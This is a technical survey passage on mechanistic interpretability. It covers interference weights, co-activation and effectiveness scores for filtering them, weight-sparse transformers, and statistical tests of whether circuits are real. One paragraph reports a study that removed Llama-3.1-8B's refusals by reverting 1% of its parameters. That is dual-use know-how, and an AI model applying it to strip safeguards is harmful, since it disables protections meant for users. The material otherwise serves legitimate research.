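The weights of these heads fit their apparent roles. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$, which indicate whether a head tends to match similar or opposing vectors, are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. This result does not depend on any prompt or dictionary. Kamath and colleagues still call their account preliminary because they do not know how many kinds of statement the heads can check.

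Even a complete list of feature pairs does not determine the attention pattern, because the attention a head gives to one position also depends on the scores of the others. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first receives 67% of the attention. Adding a token with a score of 4 reduces this to 11%, although the first token is unchanged. A general account of a connection through attention must therefore also cover what else is likely to be in the text.

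The method also gives up the linear edges through MLP layers that transcoders provide, so the strengths of these edges may be valid only near the prompt under study. Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream at every layer to avoid the huge number of routes through chains of heads. Several heads in the same layer can still contribute to an edge, but no edge runs through heads in successive layers. They considered two alternatives, but both led to larger reconstruction errors. With these tools, researchers have to choose between fixed weights through the MLPs and a fuller explanation of attention.

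## Interference weights and the measures used to filter them

Outside a narrow domain such as addition, interference makes virtual weights hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Some were to related features, such as one for Ultimate frisbee, but many were to features with no clear link to games.

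They then sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections against about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive virtual weights, a significant proportion linked features that were never active on the same token. The researchers treat this result as suggestive, because these features might be active together on some tokens in a larger sample.

### Why unrelated features have connections

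A residual stream with *d* dimensions can hold at most *d* directions at right angles to one another. If a model has more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Any overlap between the direction one feature writes and the direction another reads gives the two features a nonzero virtual weight.

Three features in two dimensions can have directions of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. If each feature writes and reads along the same direction, it connects to itself with strength 1 and to each of the others with strength −0.5. No arrangement in the plane makes all the unwanted connections zero.

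A network can tolerate this if its features are rarely active together. When only feature 1 is active, the other two receive −0.5, and their units output zero because they do so for any negative input. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct value. Because overlap does damage only when features occur together, training can let features that never do so overlap strongly. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, saw signs of this in a small network with two groups of 100 features that never occurred together. Weights between the groups varied more than weights within them, and some were very large and negative.

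For *n* features with directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions, the squares of all the inner products add up to at least *n*²/*d*. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the total is at least 500. The features' inner products with themselves contribute 100, so the other 9,900 entries in the table of weights contribute at least 400. The root-mean-square size of those entries is therefore at least 0.2, a fifth of the strength of an intended connection.

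### Two definitions and a toy model

Olah and colleagues offer two main definitions of interference. One compares the observed weight with an ideal weight, which is roughly what the connection would be if the model could train a separate weight for every pair of features:

$$U_{\text{observed}} = U_{\text{ideal}} + U_{\text{interference}}$$

The other definition uses the effect on the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimizes. A weight is real if removing it raises the loss, and interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

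The two definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 1.0 and the observed weight is 0.7, the first definition counts the difference of −0.3 as interference. Under the second, the whole observed weight is real because the model would do worse without it. The ideal weight is also harder to find. An expanded model with a weight for every pair of features might learn connections that the original lacked the capacity for, and its weights would then describe a better model than the one under study.

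*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) points out that when features are correlated, a network can arrange their directions so that the overlap reinforces the right output. Removing a connection that comes from this kind of overlap would raise the loss, so the connection is not interference by the loss definition.

To see interference where they knew the right answer, Olah and colleagues trained a network to copy 100 inputs through a layer of only 20 dimensions:

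$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each input was active 2% of the time. The virtual weights are the 10,000 entries of $U = W^{\top}W$, and copying needs only the 100 that connect each input to its own output.

The researchers then trained a second network from a different random seed and plotted its weights against those of the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The interference differed because it depends on how each network happened to arrange its directions, while the task determines the real weights. In fully trained networks, the interference weights had more structure but still did not match between networks.

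Comparing seeds is an appealing test because it doesn't require measuring the loss for every weight, but for a language model it would mean training the model twice and matching the features of two dictionaries.

A cutoff on size would remove much of the interference in the copying network, but it would work less well in real models. In an earlier one-layer language model, the sensible and strange connections of a feature for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and more complicated connections to learn. They had to search for settings that worked, and the resemblance did not last when they trained the networks to convergence. The toy model shows that interference can produce what researchers see in language models, but other causes could produce it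 too.

### Scoring connections by co-activation

Measuring the loss with and without each weight is too expensive for a large dictionary. A cheaper approach is to check how active the two features are on the same tokens. Ameisen and colleagues use two such scores. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st}$$

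where $V_{st}$ is the virtual weight from source *s* to target *t*, and $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their activations. It measures the source's average direct contribution per token, counting only tokens where the target is active. This is close to averaging the direct edges of many attribution graphs.

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more importance to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations often have no clear meaning:

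$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

The table shows both scores for three made-up pairs of features over 1,000 tokens. In the second and third pairs, the two features are always active together, each with an activation of 10.

| Pair | Virtual weight | Tokens with both active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Often together | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
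| Rarely active, but always together | 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.0 |

Both scores filter out the weight of 2.0 and keep the weight of 0.1, but they differ on the rare pair. ERA is lower when a pair is active on fewer tokens, while TWERA depends on how much the target receives when it is active, so TWERA can pick out connections between rare features.

When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top connections made sense. The ultimate frisbee feature and another feature for naming games stayed near the top, and many unrelated features dropped out.

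### What co-activation misses

The scores remove large interference weights, but Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights also had high TWERA scores. The co-activation statistics therefore largely determined the ranking. Two features can be active together just because their subjects occur together in text. If their directions also overlap slightly by accident, TWERA may rank the connection highly even though it has little effect on either feature.

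The scores also depend on the dataset. Suppose the first pair in the table is active together on ten of every 1,000 tokens in a new dataset, with activations of 10. The pair's ERA rises from 0 to 0.2, twice the score of the "often together" pair. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think this dependence limits TWERA's reliability as a weight-based method. A diagram filtered by co-activation describes the sampled text, and a connection it leaves out may matter on other text.

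A more basic problem is that ERA and TWERA can miss inhibition. Suppose a target feature is active when its input exceeds 1, and other features supply an input of 4. A source feature with activation 3 and a virtual weight of −2 contributes −6, so the total is −2 and the target stays inactive. If this happens whenever the source is active, the two features never co-activate, so ERA and TWERA are both zero even though the source suppresses the target.

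Successful inhibition looks the same in co-activation data as a large interference weight between unrelated features. A filter based on co-activation could therefore erase mechanisms like the one in Haiku, where features for well-known names suppress the "can't answer" features. To tell inhibition from interference, a researcher has to determine what the target feature would do without the connection. In the example, removing the connection raises the target's input from −2 to 4 and turns the feature on.

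### Effectiveness and helpfulness

*Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) scores connections by their effect on the model's output. Its two measures distinguish how large a weight's effect is from how useful the weight is to the model.

*Effectiveness* estimates how much the output probabilities would change without the weight. The researchers call it Fisher effectiveness because the estimate uses the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the probabilities are to small changes in the logits. For a weight *w* that leads directly to the logit of output token *j*, it is

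$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1 - p_j)\big]$$

where *s* is the activation of the source and $p_j$ is the probability of the token. A large weight has little effect if it promotes a token that is never plausible when the source is active. With *s* = 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.01% has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 50% has an effectiveness of 0.125, about 280 times as high.

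*Helpfulness* is the average increase in loss when the weight is removed. For the same kind of weight, the increase on one token is

$$\Delta \ell = \log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\, \mathbb{1}[j \text{ is the right token}]$$

If a weight adds 2 to the logit of the right token and that token has a probability of 50%, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.43 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). If it adds 2 to the logit of a wrong token with a probability of 1%, removing it lowers the loss by about 0.009 nats. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell whether a weight helps or hurts on average.

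Turner and colleagues also address inhibition. For most weights into a feature, they compute the feature's activation with and without the weight, including whether it crosses its threshold. In the inhibition example, the activation is 0 with the weight and 4 without it, so they credit the weight with a change of −4.

### A harmful weight in a trained model

To apply these measures, Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It has no normalization, so every path through its weights is a fixed product of matrices. They added a transcoder with 4,096 features and wrote out a separate weight for every connection among input tokens, positions, features and output tokens, including connections through attention. This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million virtual weights.

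The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to an output token promotes "utions". This token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. If each virtual weight could be trained separately, there would be no benefit to making this one large.

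The model still predicts the word correctly because several paths contribute to the answer. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". But all three score the correct answer, "E", fairly highly, while the wrong answers that one path scores highly get little support from the others.

The "utions" weight has about a thousandth of the effectiveness of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top outputs are also plausible continuations in capital letters.

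This example is especially convincing because it needs no learned dictionary. The input and output tokens have obvious meanings, so a badly labeled feature can't explain the strange connection.

Large virtual weights can be helpful, as they were for a feature for Chinese text whose largest positive weights were to the Chinese full stop and to pieces of Chinese characters. The results were less clear for a feature for the ends of French and other European words. Its largest weights promoted Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved these down, but other harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

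Inhibition also matters for another feature, which is strongly active only on newlines in code blocks. Its direct weight from the newline token is small, and its most effective inputs include negative weights from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies similar input on newlines and other whitespace, and the negative weights keep the feature from responding strongly to the other whitespace. An analyst who looked only at large positive weights would instead see connections from token positions, which another path almost exactly cancels.

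Across the whole model, weights with very low effectiveness neither helped nor hurt much, as expected. Weights in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful in a sample of 1,111, and in each family of connections the top helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. A high effectiveness score is therefore good evidence that a connection is real, but a moderate score is not.

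### The weights that remain after pruning

If interference were the only obstacle to reading a model's weights, removing it should leave a small set of meaningful connections. Turner and colleagues tested this by removing the least effective weights first and measuring the loss on held-out text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly among the 4,096 tokens.

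| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Most virtual weights are dispensable, and removing them by effectiveness worked far better than removing them by size. But the 50 million weights left in the last row are still about 17 times the original model's parameter count. Keeping only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the number of original parameters, hurt performance badly.

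A more accurate filter would probably not solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Many of these effects were tiny or uncertain, but weights with a statistically clear benefit still made up tens of percent of the sample. A single-layer model would therefore have tens of millions of helpful connections to interpret.

Fewer weights are needed if small contributions can be dropped. The most helpful 2.4% of weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, which would be about 8 million weights in the full model. Keeping 99% of the total would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. These figures add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so they do not measure how the model would perform with all the other weights removed at once.

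Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the units they chose. For example, a word fragment in capitals is usually followed by another fragment in capitals. If each side had a single feature for "capitals", one connection could express this rule. With 1,000 individual fragments on each side, the rule takes a million weights. Because all of these weights are helpful, removing interference cannot simplify the description.

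Parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues favor, splits a model's weights into simpler components and uses those as the units of analysis. It may not avoid interference, since components that communicate through the residual stream also have virtual weights between them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers have not tested whether the method can separate intended connections from a known interference component.

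### From one layer to many

These measurements are easier to make and interpret in a one-layer model than in a deep one. In a deep model, most connections run between learned features, so a connection may look strange because of interference, a wrong label or a feature that mixes several concepts. A weight between two features in the middle of the network also affects the output through many later layers, which makes its effectiveness harder to compute. A deep model also has far more weights to score.

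Turner and colleagues say that their measures do not scale well to frontier models, and they expect researchers to need substitutes that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA. In the one-layer model, effectiveness was quite similar to a version of expected attribution, but that version included the correction for inhibition, and the agreement may not hold across many layers. Olah and colleagues suggest measuring how much each weight in a small random sample affects a large model's loss, then checking how well the substitutes predict those effects.

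The share of interference could also differ in larger models. The small transformer was trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training ended. A larger model has more room for features in its wider residual stream, but it presumably also has more features to represent.

Learning the scores of many weights together may reduce the computation needed. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a score for every component at once while randomly varying how many components stay intact. The paper uses this method to find which of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's parameters make it refuse requests. Returning 1% of the parameters to their values before instruction training removed the refusals and preserved the model's other abilities. The result covers one behavior and the model's original parameters, but it suggests that scoring weights by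 their joint effect is feasible in a model with billions of them.

### Whether alignment research can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues suggest that researchers may be able to ignore interference weights when studying alignment, meaning whether a model's learned goals and behavior match what its developers intended. Interference is essentially noise that training tolerates, so the mechanisms a model has learned should be in its real weights. Interference might matter more for adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, because one hypothesis is that interference weights partly cause these failures.

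The researchers consider this view likely, or at least "directionally true", but say it "warrants serious scrutiny". They also think a global analysis of models may depend on it being true, because otherwise a complete account of the weights would have to include all the noise.

Their caution is reasonable because both the loss and the co-activation scores are averages over a sample of text, and a deployed model will process text unlike that sample. If two features with a virtual weight of 2.0 between them are never active together in the training data but are in an unusual conversation, the connection will affect the model's behavior whether or not training selected it.

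Filtering could also remove a real mechanism that the model rarely uses. Turner and colleagues measured effectiveness over about 537 million tokens. A connection that matters on one token in ten billion would probably never be active in that sample, so it would score zero. Some of the behaviors alignment researchers care about are rare, such as a harmful response to an unusual trigger, and averaging over ordinary text is a poor way to find them.

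Filtering weights therefore seems reasonable when a researcher is explaining what a model usually does, provided the researcher names the dataset. A claim that the model has no mechanism for some behavior needs stronger support, such as tests on text chosen to activate the relevant features together.

### Training models with few weights

Another strategy is to train a model that has few connections from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many dimensions.

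The researchers compared sparse and dense models that had the same overall loss, using pruning to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. One of them, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to end a string. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head uses both to copy the type to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a researcher could inspect every connection without choosing prompts first.

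More complex tasks, such as counting nested brackets, were harder. The main components of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections, and its other parts add 1,217. Gao and colleagues also found that some concepts were still spread over several nodes that had other functions, so sparse training reduces superposition but doesn't eliminate it.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match frontier models, and keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. As an alternative, they propose training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's activation for quotation-mark type and translated the change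 to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark.

Later work casts doubt on the circuits more than on the sparse models. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison and found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task: writing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. This circuit was more than 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. In other cases, a node had different roles in the pruned circuit and the full model. Drori set removed components to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average value, which may give more faithful results.

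Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than circuits. They removed a weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, matters on the words "import" and "from" in code. They accepted a rule only if, on ten new text samples, it accounted for most of the weight's effect while covering no more than half of all tokens.

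| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe across ordinary text. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in these models have no reliable rule for when they matter. Some may need rules about meaning or longer passages, which the method cannot express. Even a reliable rule doesn't explain what a weight computes.

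One could instead make the transcoder's connections sparse, which would leave the original model unchanged. In *Sparsely Connected Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Drori trains features that each depend on only a few earlier ones and calls the first results moderately encouraging. To save memory, one version uses an ordinary, densely connected transcoder to determine which features should be active. Its sparse connections are therefore better at explaining how strongly a feature is active than why it is active at all.

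## Tests that separate a reusable mechanism from a coincidence

Combining graphs, clustering features and filtering weights all produce candidates for reusable mechanisms. Suppose a researcher finds the same group of features in the attribution graphs of many prompts and concludes that the model reuses this group as a mechanism. The conclusion rests on several premises, and each has a rival explanation:

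| Premise | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| The group recurs more often than luck would produce. | The researcher examined thousands of candidates, and a few recurred by chance. |
| The recurrence does not depend on the researcher's choices. | The researcher picked the features, prompts or thresholds that gave a pattern. |
| The group responds to the task that the prompts share. | The group responds to words that the prompts share. |
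| The group corresponds to something in the original model. | The transcoder learned a unit that the model does not have. |
| The model uses the group in the same way on each prompt. | The group is active but has no effect, or its effect differs from prompt to prompt. |

No single experiment rules out every rival explanation. For example, if a group recurs on new prompts that follow the same template, luck becomes an unlikely explanation, but shared words remain a likely one.

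### How much recurrence luck can produce

Suppose a feature appears in 5% of a model's attribution graphs, whatever the prompts are about. In a set of 20 graphs, it appears once on average. The probability that it appears in at least six is

$$P(X \ge 6) = \sum_{k=6}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.05^k\, 0.95^{20-k} \approx 0.0003$$

If the researcher chose a feature in advance, six appearances would be strong evidence that something about these prompts activates it. But among 10,000 independent features of this kind, about three would reach six appearances by chance, and a researcher who reported only those three would seem to have found the core of a circuit.

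Raising the threshold reduces the expected number of features that pass by chance to about 0.3 at seven appearances and 0.03 at eight. The Bonferroni correction sets the error rate allowed for each feature by dividing the acceptable overall error rate by the number of candidates. To keep the chance of any false discovery among 10,000 features below 5%, each feature must pass a test with an error rate of 0.000005, which here means eight appearances.

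This rule is strict and can discard real mechanisms. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the accepted candidates. Franco and colleagues limited this rate to 5% when they tested whether descriptions of attention signals worked better than chance. At that limit, about ten of 200 accepted features may be false.

The calculation also changes when its assumptions fail:

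- Some features are more common. A feature that appears in 20% of all graphs has about a 20% chance of appearing in at least six of 20.
- Groups recur more easily than single features. If a group counts as present whenever any member is active, a random group of ten 5% features is present on about 40% of prompts. It has an 88% chance of reaching six.
- Prompts from one template are not independent. Suppose the 20 prompts consist of four templates with five versions each, and each feature is active on all versions of a template or on none. A feature then needs only two templates to pass, which has a probability of 1.4%. About 140 of the 10,000 features would pass instead of three.

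Correlations between features don't change the expected number that pass a test by chance, but they make those features more likely to pass in groups. If a dictionary has split one concept into several features, all of them may pass by chance together and look like a supernode.

### Comparing a group with matched random groups

A researcher can handle the first two problems by comparing the candidate with random groups that have the same number of features, in the same layers, with similar frequencies. If four of 999 random groups recur at least as often as the candidate, the estimated probability of that much recurrence by chance is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

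The frequencies used to match the random groups must come from other prompts, because matching on the prompts under study would give them the same recurrence by construction. The comparison must also account for how the candidate was selected. If it is the best of 500 clusters, the fair comparison is with the best of 500 random groups.

Circuit researchers began to use formal tests of this kind fairly recently. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits made of attention heads, MLP layers and their connections. They started from three properties that an ideal circuit should have:

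- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of the remaining parts should be statistically independent of the full model's performance.
- Minimality: every edge in the circuit should matter more than an irrelevant edge would. To estimate the effect of an irrelevant edge, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those paths.

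The two synthetic circuits, which were built into a transformer, fit the ideal well. The other four came from trained models. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and "greater than" circuits passed none of the three tests. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, or half of the "greater than" circuit's edges, caused little loss.

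Both of these circuits still matched the full model better than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges did, so they were far from arbitrary, even though they contained unnecessary parts. Passing a test means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation.

Their results also show why damage alone is a poor measure of importance. On the IOI and "greater than" tasks, replacing all the model's signals with signals from a similar prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's signals.

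### Matching the wording

Comparing a group of features with random groups of matching frequency does not rule out shared wording, since the features may recur only because the prompts use the same words. For example, a feature for the phrase "the state containing" is rare in ordinary text but active on every prompt that uses the phrase. To test for this, a researcher needs some prompts that use the same words for a different task and others that present the original task in new words.

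Changing a prompt's wording can greatly change the circuit found for it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a separate circuit of edges for each of 1,000 prompts on which GPT-2 small has to match a verb to its subject. The prompts came from several templates, and the circuits fell into two groups by template, overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the IOI and "greater than" tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

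Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase it in practically unlimited ways. They hoped that training with sparse weights would push a model toward one circuit for all templates, but found no strong evidence that it does.

A failure on new wording is ambiguous. The group may have been responding to particular words, or it may be a real mechanism that the model uses only for certain phrasings. Prompts that keep the old words but change the task can help separate these cases, because a word detector should stay active on them and a mechanism for the original task should not.

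### New prompts and resampled datasets

Choosing among many possible analyses can create or exaggerate a pattern. In their interventions, Ameisen and colleagues used the layers where suppressing a supernode had the largest effect. If an intervention has no real effect, but its measured effects in ten layer ranges vary randomly around zero, the largest of the ten will average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero.

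The remedy is to choose the features, layers, intervention strength and success criterion before looking at new prompts. Features that recurred only by chance rarely pass a test set up this way. The chance that any of the three features from the earlier example would again appear in at least six of 20 new graphs is about one in a thousand.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that an explanation can look faithful on the data used to discover it and still fail to generalize. Using different examples of the same concept can also produce a substantially different circuit. The paper aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset used to discover it.

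In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much circuits change with the data. They applied EAP-IG, the gradient-based method described earlier, to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one procedure, bootstrap resampling, they sampled the original prompts with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size, so some prompts appeared more than once and others not at all. They repeated this 100 times and compared the resulting circuits.

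| Change to the data | Average Jaccard similarity of circuits | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs. The last row is not fully comparable with the others because the researchers did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts.

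Méloux and colleagues found high similarity under paraphrasing, but they compared circuits from datasets, where averaging can hide differences between templates. Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The studies may also have reworded prompts to different degrees.

A difference of a few edges greatly lowers the Jaccard similarity of small circuits, and many of the Llama circuits had fewer than 30 edges. If two circuits have seven edges each and differ in two of them, they share five of the nine distinct edges between them, so their similarity is 0.56.

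Some of the instability comes from the model itself. For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues also measured each edge's effect exactly, by replacing its signal and rerunning the model instead of using gradients. The standard deviation of an edge's effect over prompts was often about half of its mean, so an edge with an average effect of 1 could easily have an effect of 0.5 on one prompt and 1.5 on another. With EAP, a simpler gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Better estimates can remove the noise that EAP adds, but not the variation in the model itself.

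Wu and colleagues reduced this noise by changing how EAP-IG averages gradients. EAP-IG moves the input gradually from one prompt to the other and weights each step's gradient equally. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how much the edge's activation changed during that step. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first step, where the gradient is 5, and rises to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 3 by the total change of 1 and gets 3. CEAP gets 5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which is closer to the true effect because the activation changed only while the gradient was 1. In tests on random subsets of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least about as much as those of EAP-IG.

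Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard similarity exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. A researcher could apply the same idea to a supernode by repeating the grouping on resampled prompts and reporting how often each member reappears in the group.

### Interventions that could fail

A group can recur reliably and still have no effect on the model's output, so interventions are needed to show that the model uses it. The most direct test is to apply the same intervention to new prompts without adjusting it for each one. Such adjustments can make a large difference, as Birardi and Paulo's swap tests on U.S. capitals showed.

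Some interventions are almost certain to succeed. Suppose that in a graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues point out that when the attention patterns are frozen, suppressing A weakens B nearly automatically, because the experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Checking whether C and "Austin" weaken too is more informative. Freezing attention also hides any effect that A has by changing the attention patterns, so a test on new prompts is more demanding if those patterns can change.

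Suppression can show that a group matters, but not what information it carries. An interchange intervention is better suited to testing that. It comes from causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a simple causal model describes what a network computes. The researcher runs the network on a base prompt and a source prompt, then replaces the group's activations on the base prompt with those from the source prompt. If the group carries a certain variable, the network should answer the base prompt as if only that variable had changed to its value in the source prompt.

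For example, let the base prompt ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and let the source prompt ask for the largest city in the state containing Oakland. After the swap, different hypotheses predict different answers:

| What the group carries | Answer to the base prompt after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | Austin |
| The kind of city requested | Houston |
| The state | Sacramento |
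| The final answer | Los Angeles |

"Houston" would be especially informative because it is not the normal answer to either prompt. Over a set *P* of prompt pairs, the success rate is

$$\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbb{1}\Big[M\big(b;\, G \leftarrow G(s)\big) = H\big(b;\, V \leftarrow V(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here *b* and *s* are the base and source prompts, *M* is the network, *G* is the group, *H* is the hypothesized causal model, and *V* is the variable that *G* supposedly carries.

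The model produced the inserted activations on a real prompt, so the researcher doesn't have to choose an intervention strength. A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the group may carry only part of the variable while other features or the error terms carry the rest. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that incomplete groups are one reason they often had to amplify features well beyond their normal range.

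### Looking for the worst prompts

An explanation can succeed on average yet fail on a particular kind of prompt. To look for such prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits on a million pairs of inputs each in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They kept the circuit's signals from one input and replaced all signals outside it with those from the other. They then measured the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the circuit and the full model, which is zero when the two are identical.

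| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| "Greater than" | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit's worst failures often involved romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. The dataset contained only eight objects, so other kinds of object could cause further failures.

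The "greater than" circuit had no comparable weakness. Even on its ten worst pairs, its most likely answer matched the full model's. Those pairs combined a late year such as 94, which few two-digit numbers exceed, with an early one such as 01, which almost all of them exceed. The two inputs produce very different output probabilities, so the divergence is high even for a fairly good circuit.

Other measures can also produce misleading extreme scores. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the gap between the circuit and the model, divided by the change in the model's output between two contrasting prompts. This is the same ratio as the NDF score described earlier, but without the upper limit. If the model's output changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.76, the unfaithfulness is 0.05. If the changes are 0.02 and 0.06, the gap is still 0.04, but the unfaithfulness is 2. Wu and colleagues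 found that extremely poor scores tend to occur when the model's change is small, so researchers should examine the worst prompts individually before rejecting a circuit because of them.

Random sampling can also bound the rate of common failures. If an explanation fails on 5% of prompts, the chance that 59 random prompts contain no failure is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A researcher who sees 59 successes in a row can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. Rare failures need far more data. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, a tight bound on the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 samples. Writing unusual prompts or searching for them automatically is more practical for finding a failure that occurs once in a million prompts.

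### When the transcoder uses a different mechanism

All the evidence from attribution graphs depends on the transcoder. Researchers call a replacement model mechanistically faithful if it computes its outputs the same way as the original.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether attribution graphs predict how features affect one another in the original model. They removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much later features changed. The size of the change had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted. This correlation compares rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which features affect one another most. But the test used absolute values, so it could not detect errors in whether one feature promotes or suppresses another.

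The local replacement model's predictions became less reliable across more layers. When the researchers made the same change to it and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Errors then compounded with each layer, so the predicted direction of the effect gradually became less accurate and its predicted size could become wildly wrong. A claim that an early group controls the output through many layers therefore needs a direct test in the original model.

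A transcoder can even learn a mechanism that the original does not have. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed this with a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

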